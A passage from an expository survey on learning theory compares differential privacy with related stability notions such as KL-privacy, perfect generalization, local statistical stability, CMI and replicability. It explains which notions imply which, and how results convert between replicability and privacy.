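| Output distributions after one record changes | Differential privacy, TV stability | On-average KL-privacy |
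| Output distributions on two fresh samples | | Typical stability, perfect generalization |
| Exact outputs on two fresh samples, with a shared seed | | Replicability |
| Knowledge of the data before and after seeing the output | | Max-information, local statistical stability, conditional mutual information |

The conditions in the last column allow exceptions on unlikely datasets. Suppose the records are $n$ bits, with $n$ even, and an algorithm outputs 1 if the first half are all 1 and the second half all 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the bits are independent draws from one distribution, the output is 1 with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so this pattern detector almost always acts like a constant. But changing any bit of the one dataset that gives 1 changes the output to 0, so the detector is not differentially private for any $\delta < 1$. It also has $\gamma = 1$ if the loss is 1 when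 the output differs from the test bit and 0 otherwise.

### On-average KL-privacy

Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, replace the worst case in differential privacy with an average. Let $S$ be a random sample and let $S'$ be the same sample with one record replaced by a fresh draw. An algorithm has on-average KL-privacy $\varepsilon$ if

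$$\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(A(S)\,\|\,A(S'))\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, take the mean of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average divergence is $1/(n^2\sigma^2)$, or 0.01 for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. The algorithm is not differentially private, because one record can be arbitrarily large and move the mean by any amount.

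For algorithms that sample from a Gibbs distribution, on-average KL-privacy is equivalent to generalization. Such an algorithm chooses model $f$ with probability

$$p_S(f) = \frac{\pi(f)}{C(S)}\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f, z_i)\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is a fixed distribution, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the data influence the choice, and $C(S)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The exponential mechanism has this form. If a fresh record $z$ replaces $z_i$, then

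$$\ln\frac{p_S(f)}{p_{S'}(f)} = \lambda\big[\ell(f, z) - \ell(f, z_i)\big] + \ln C(S') - \ln C(S).$$

Now average over the data and over $f$ drawn from $p_S$. The last two terms cancel, because $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution. The first term becomes the loss on new data minus the loss on a training record, so the average divergence is exactly

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R_P - R_S].$$

Uniform stability bounds this gap by $\gamma$. A $\gamma$-stable Gibbs algorithm therefore has on-average KL-privacy at most $\lambda\gamma$, even though $\gamma$ refers to only one loss function. This result derives a form of privacy from uniform stability unusually directly, but it protects people only on average and applies only to Gibbs algorithms.

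### Typical stability and perfect generalization

In *Typical Stability*, Bassily and Freund (2016) compare whole samples instead of neighbouring datasets. Their condition requires the output distributions on typical samples from the same population to be close in the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ sense, and ignores a set of samples with small total probability. It suits the concentrated queries they proposed for correlated records, even if those queries have unbounded sensitivity.

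Cummings and colleagues introduced perfect generalization, a special case for independent records, in the same year. For every population $P$, there must be a distribution $\mathrm{Sim}_P$, chosen without seeing the sample $S$, such that with probability at least $1-\beta$ over $S$, $A(S)$ and $\mathrm{Sim}_P$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-close. Anyone who knows the population could then produce nearly the same output without the data.

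A differentially private algorithm need not satisfy perfect generalization with the same $\varepsilon$. For example, releasing the mean of 10,000 fair bits with Laplace noise of scale 0.001 is private at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The sample mean typically differs from the population mean by about 0.005, so if a simulator adds the same noise to the population mean, its probabilities for some outputs differ from the algorithm's by a factor of $e^5$. Reducing this factor to $e^{0.1}$ requires noise of scale 0.05, fifty times as much.

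Cummings and colleagues prove that a pure $\varepsilon$-private algorithm with a finite set $Y$ of outputs satisfies perfect generalization with parameter

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\ln(2|Y|/\beta)},$$

and that the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ is unavoidable in general.

Max-information, from Dwork and colleagues (2015), compares the pair $(A(S), S)$ with $(A(S), S')$, where $S'$ is an independent sample. The probability of every event under the first pair must be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the second, plus $\delta$. If an output reveals much about its own sample, some event will violate this bound.

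### Local statistical stability

Ligett and Shenfeld (2019), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, asked how far a stability condition can be weakened before it stops protecting reused data. Let $x$ be a record chosen at random from the sample. The stability loss of an output $r$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of $x$ before and after someone sees $r$:

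$$L(r) = \mathrm{TV}\big(\Pr[x],\ \Pr[x \mid r]\big).$$

An algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-local-statistically stable if $\mathbb{E}_r[\max\{L(r) - \varepsilon,\, 0\}] \le \delta$, where $L(r)$ is the stability loss of output $r$. Outputs with a large loss must therefore be rare. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are not privacy parameters.

Publishing one random record out of $n$ has a stability loss of at most $1/n$, because the other $n-1$ records remain as uncertain as before. For the exact mean of $n$ bits, $L(r)$ is the distance between the sample mean and the population mean, which is about 0.005 for 10,000 fair bits. The predictor that encodes the dataset in the low-order digits of its output has a stability loss close to 1 on a large domain, because those digits reveal every record.

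Ligett and Shenfeld prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for adaptive generalization with statistical queries and other averages of bounded functions, assuming the answers are accurate on the sample. To see why it is necessary, suppose the answers so far have a large stability loss. The analyst then asks a final query that equals 1 on the records those answers made more likely and 0 elsewhere. Given the answers, the expected sample average of this query exceeds its population average by exactly $L(r)$, so an answer close to the sample average is likely to be far from the population average. Because this argument uses an extra query, the necessary and sufficient conditions differ by one query.

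The condition is preserved under post-processing and adaptive composition, but the composition theorem assumes that each algorithm is stable under every distribution of the data that the earlier answers could produce, not only for independent records. A single exact average is stable for independent records, but a thousand such averages can reveal enough about the data to cause overfitting. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* noted in 2022 that local statistical stability had not yet led to new algorithms.

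Alabdulmohsin showed that an algorithm generalizes in expectation under every bounded loss only if the average of $L(r)$ over all outputs vanishes, and that a small average implies a small generalization gap with high probability. Under a single loss, a small average gap does not guarantee that the gap is usually small. For example, a learner can memorize the training labels and then flip a coin to decide whether to return them or their opposites. If its loss on new inputs is always ½, its gap is either ½ or −½, with an average of zero.

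### Conditional mutual information

To measure how recognizable the training data are, Steinke and Zakynthinou arrange $2n$ records in $n$ pairs and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which record enters the training set. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that the output provides about the $n$ coin flips when all $2n$ records are known. It lies between 0 and $n\ln 2$, and for losses in $[0,1]$ the expected generalization gap is at most

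$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

An $\varepsilon$-private algorithm has conditional mutual information (CMI) of at most order $\varepsilon^2n$, so its generalization gap is at most of order $\varepsilon$. CMI is also small for learners that depend on only a few training records, and every class with finite VC dimension has a learner with small CMI.

Neither uniform stability nor low CMI implies the other. For example, the exact mean of $n$ real numbers drawn from a continuous distribution on $[0,1]$ is uniformly stable, with $\gamma = 1/n$ under the absolute loss. But different coin flips give different means, so the output determines every flip and the CMI is $n\ln 2$. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is 1.18, which is useless.

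In the other direction, a learner that puts its threshold at the largest training point labelled 0 has only the trivial $\gamma = 1$. But its output depends on one record, so its CMI is at most $\ln(2n)$, and for $n = 10{,}000$ the generalization gap is at most 0.045.

Steinke and Zakynthinou also consider evaluated CMI, which measures only the information in the model's losses. This measure is closer to uniform stability, but a stable algorithm can still encode its data in the small digits of its losses, so stability can limit this information only with some added noise or rounding.

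*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives an example where most bounds based on relative entropy don't predict generalization but uniform stability does. For discrete data, it also proves bounds on the generalization gap of private algorithms, and these bounds tend to zero as $n$ grows even when $\varepsilon$ stays constant. A constant $\varepsilon$ can therefore be enough for generalization, even though it guarantees only a constant $\gamma$.

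### Replicability

Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell introduced replicability in 2022 to formalize the idea that a repeated study should reach the same conclusion. An algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if, for every population,

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}\big[A(S, r) = A(S', r)\big] \ge 1 - \rho,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent samples and both runs use the same random seed $r$. A research team can publish its seed, and a second team can then check the result on new data.

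The mean of $n$ bits becomes replicable if we round it to a grid with spacing $w$ and a random offset determined by the seed. Two sample means at distance $d < w$ then round to different grid points with probability $d/w$. For two samples of 10,000 fair bits, the means differ by about 0.0056 on average, so $w = 0.056$ gives $\rho \approx 0.1$. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.028.

This algorithm is not usefully private, even if the offset stays secret. In that case, its output is uniformly distributed on an interval of length $w$ around the sample mean. Changing one bit can shift the interval by $1/n$, which makes outputs with total probability 0.0018 impossible. Differential privacy therefore requires $\delta \ge 0.0018$, which is 18 times $1/n$.

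### Which conditions imply which?

The table shows whether an algorithm that satisfies one condition must also satisfy another. Differential privacy here means a small $\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$ well below $1/n$.

| From | To | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Uniform stability of the expected loss | Yes, for every loss in $[0,1]$ |
| Uniform stability | Differential privacy | No: the exact mean of $n$ bits |
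| TV stability | Differential privacy | No: publishing one random record |
| Pure differential privacy | On-average KL-privacy | Yes, at level $\varepsilon^2/2$ |
| On-average KL-privacy | Differential privacy | No: the noisy mean of normal data |
| Pure differential privacy | Perfect generalization | Yes for finite outputs, but $\varepsilon$ grows by about $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Perfect generalization | Differential privacy | No: the pattern detector |
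| Differential privacy | Local statistical stability | Yes |
| Local statistical stability | Differential privacy | No: publishing one random record |
| Uniform stability | Local statistical stability | No: the dataset hidden in small digits |
| Perfect generalization, replicability or local statistical stability | Uniform stability | No: the pattern detector |
| Differential privacy | Replicability | No: the noisy mean, which seldom repeats exactly |
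| Replicability | Differential privacy | No: the mean rounded to a random grid |
| Pure differential privacy | Small CMI | Yes, of order $\varepsilon^2n$ |
| Uniform stability | Small CMI | No: the exact mean of real numbers |
| Small CMI | Uniform stability | No: the threshold at the largest point labelled 0 |

Several of these failures disappear if we are allowed to replace the algorithm with another that solves the same problem. For instance, we can replace the pattern detector with an algorithm that always outputs 0.

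*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) studies such replacements for statistical tasks, including learning, estimation and hypothesis testing from independent records. A task specifies which outputs are acceptable for each population, and an algorithm solves it if its output is acceptable with high probability. The paper shows that approximate differential privacy, perfect generalization, max-information and replicability are equivalent for tasks with finitely many possible outputs.

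### From replicability to differential privacy

Suppose a 0.01-replicable algorithm solves a task with $n$ records. For at least 90% of seeds, it then has a canonical output, which it returns on at least 90% of samples. Bun and colleagues use this to build a private algorithm in four steps:

1. Draw about $\log(1/\beta)$ seeds, so that at least one of them very likely has a canonical output.
2. Split a larger dataset into separate parts of $n$ records. For each seed, run the algorithm on about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon + \log(1/\beta)$ parts.
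3. List all the outputs. The canonical output of a good seed appears many times.
4. Use an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private selection method to choose an output whose count is within order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ of the highest count.

Each record belongs to only one part, so changing it changes at most one entry in the list. The privacy of the selection therefore protects every record. The chosen output is also likely to be correct, because the original algorithm rarely fails and its incorrect outputs are usually too few to reach the required count.

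The total number of records is at most of order

$$n\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)\log(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon} + \log^2(1/\beta)\right).$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the main increase in the data the conversion requires is a factor of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, which is about 37 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, before constants. Using the conversion to release the mean of $n$ bits would be wasteful, since adding Laplace noise needs no extra data. It is more useful when the output is a classifier or another object to which we cannot simply add noise.

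### From differential privacy to replicability

The reverse conversion needs about $n^2$ records. It first runs the private algorithm on $n$ records drawn at random from a dataset of $m \approx n^2$. If the original $\varepsilon$ is constant, subsampling reduces it to about $n/m = 1/\sqrt{m}$. Redrawing all $m$ records then typically changes the log probability of an output by only a constant, because the effects of individual records partly cancel and their total grows like $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $m$. With suitable constants and a small enough $\delta$, the output distributions on two fresh samples are within a small total variation distance $\eta$.

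The last step uses correlated sampling, because two runs with close output distributions can still return different outputs. The shared seed contains a long list of random pairs $(y, u)$, where $y$ is a possible output and $u$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each run returns the first $y$ for which $u$ is at most the probability of $y$ given its own sample. Each run therefore samples from its correct distribution.

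The two runs disagree only if the first pair that either one accepts is unacceptable to the other. The areas under the two probability functions have a union of size $1 + \eta$, and a part of size $2\eta$ lies under only one of them. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\eta}{1+\eta}.$$

This step adds no records, but it may take a very long time. On average, a run examines as many pairs as there are possible outputs, which is $2^{100}$ for 100-bit outputs.

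Some tasks require quadratically more records with replicability or perfect generalization than with differential privacy. Suppose each record contains $d$ independent bits, and we want to estimate all $d$ population averages to a fixed accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes $\log d$ records without a stability condition, $\sqrt{d}$ with differential privacy, and $d$ with replicability or perfect generalization.

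We can see where the difference comes from by adding Gaussian noise to the vector of averages. Changing one record moves this vector by up to $\sqrt{d}/n$, while its sampling error has length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a fixed noise level in each coordinate, we can hide the effect of one record when $n$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, but we can hide the sampling error only when $n$ is about $d$. Bun and colleagues prove that no replicable algorithm avoids this larger sample requirement.

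Some tasks have no such gap. In the realizable case, a replicable algorithm can learn any finite class to error $\alpha$ with a number of records that grows like $1/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. Private and unrestricted learners have the same dependence on $\alpha$.

### When computing time matters

The equivalence fails for efficient algorithms under standard cryptographic assumptions. Bun and colleagues construct a task from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Their scheme also lets anyone turn an encrypted bit into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. Every record encrypts the same unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit.

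An efficient private algorithm essentially picks a random record and re-encrypts it in this way. An efficient replicable algorithm, however, would break the encryption. An attacker could create many encryptions of 0 and many of 1, run the algorithm on each collection with the same seed, and note the two canonical outputs. To decrypt an unknown message, the attacker would re-encrypt its ciphertext many times, run the algorithm on the results with the same seed, and see which canonical output appears.

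Such a separation requires some cryptographic assumption. If one-way functions do not exist, meaning that every efficiently computable function is easy to invert, then correlated sampling is efficient and so is the conversion. It is not known whether one-way functions alone are enough to separate the two conditions.

### How much randomness do these conditions need?

A replicable algorithm can use few random bits. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) relates the number of bits to global stability, the probability that a deterministic algorithm gives the same output on two independent samples. For any non-trivial task, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee global stability above ½ for every population. For example, suppose an algorithm rounds the mean of $n$ bits to a fixed grid. If the population mean is halfway between two grid points, the sample mean rounds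 to either one with about equal probability.

If the best guaranteed probability is $\eta$, a replicable algorithm needs between $\log_2(1/\eta)$ and $\log_2(1/\eta) + 1$ random bits to exceed a probability of ½. Reaching $1 - \rho$ takes at most about $\log_2(1/\rho)$ more bits. For $\eta = ¼$ and $\rho = 0.01$, nine bits are enough.

Differential privacy has a similar relationship with global stability. A globally stable algorithm yields a private one that uses about

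$$\log_2(1/\eta) + \log_2(1/\varepsilon) + \log_2(1/\delta)$$

random bits, though it may need more records. Conversely, a sufficiently private algorithm with few random bits yields a globally stable one. These results concern a single task, and answering many adaptive queries can take far more random bits.

### Is there a weaker condition that still composes well?

Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, show that a weaker privacy condition cannot make many more tasks possible if it satisfies four requirements:

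- Reordering the records or relabelling their values before the analysis does not reduce privacy.
- A private algorithm does not reveal almost the whole dataset.
- The privacy cost of $k$ analyses grows more slowly than $k$.
- Using $k$ times as many records can reduce the privacy cost of a task by a factor of about $k$.

Any algorithm that is private under such a condition has a differentially private replacement that performs the same task with only polynomially more records. With the best known composition rate and a domain that is not too small, the replacement needs about $n^2$ records. It may be computationally inefficient.

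The proof constructs an attack on any unstable algorithm. Suppose the algorithm's output distributions on two fresh samples of $m$ records often differ noticeably. If we randomly relabel the possible records before each run, each output gives roughly one bit of information for distinguishing the true dataset from very different ones. After about $m\log m$ runs, an attacker can recover almost the whole dataset. The second requirement rules this out when the privacy loss is low, so the combined loss over all the runs must be high. Because the combined loss grows more slowly than the number of runs, even one run must have a substantial loss. An algorithm with a low enough privacy loss must therefore be stable on fresh samples, and we can convert it into a differentially private one.

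TV stability fails the third requirement. An algorithm that publishes one random record has $\gamma = 1/n$, but about $n\log n$ runs reveal nearly every record, so $\gamma$ for the combined runs must grow almost in proportion to their number. Blanc and colleagues note the same linear growth for several average-case versions of differential privacy.

Uniform stability for a single loss fails the second requirement, because the predictor with hidden digits reveals every record. We also cannot always replace a uniformly stable algorithm with a private one, since thresholds on the real line have a uniformly stable learner but no private one.
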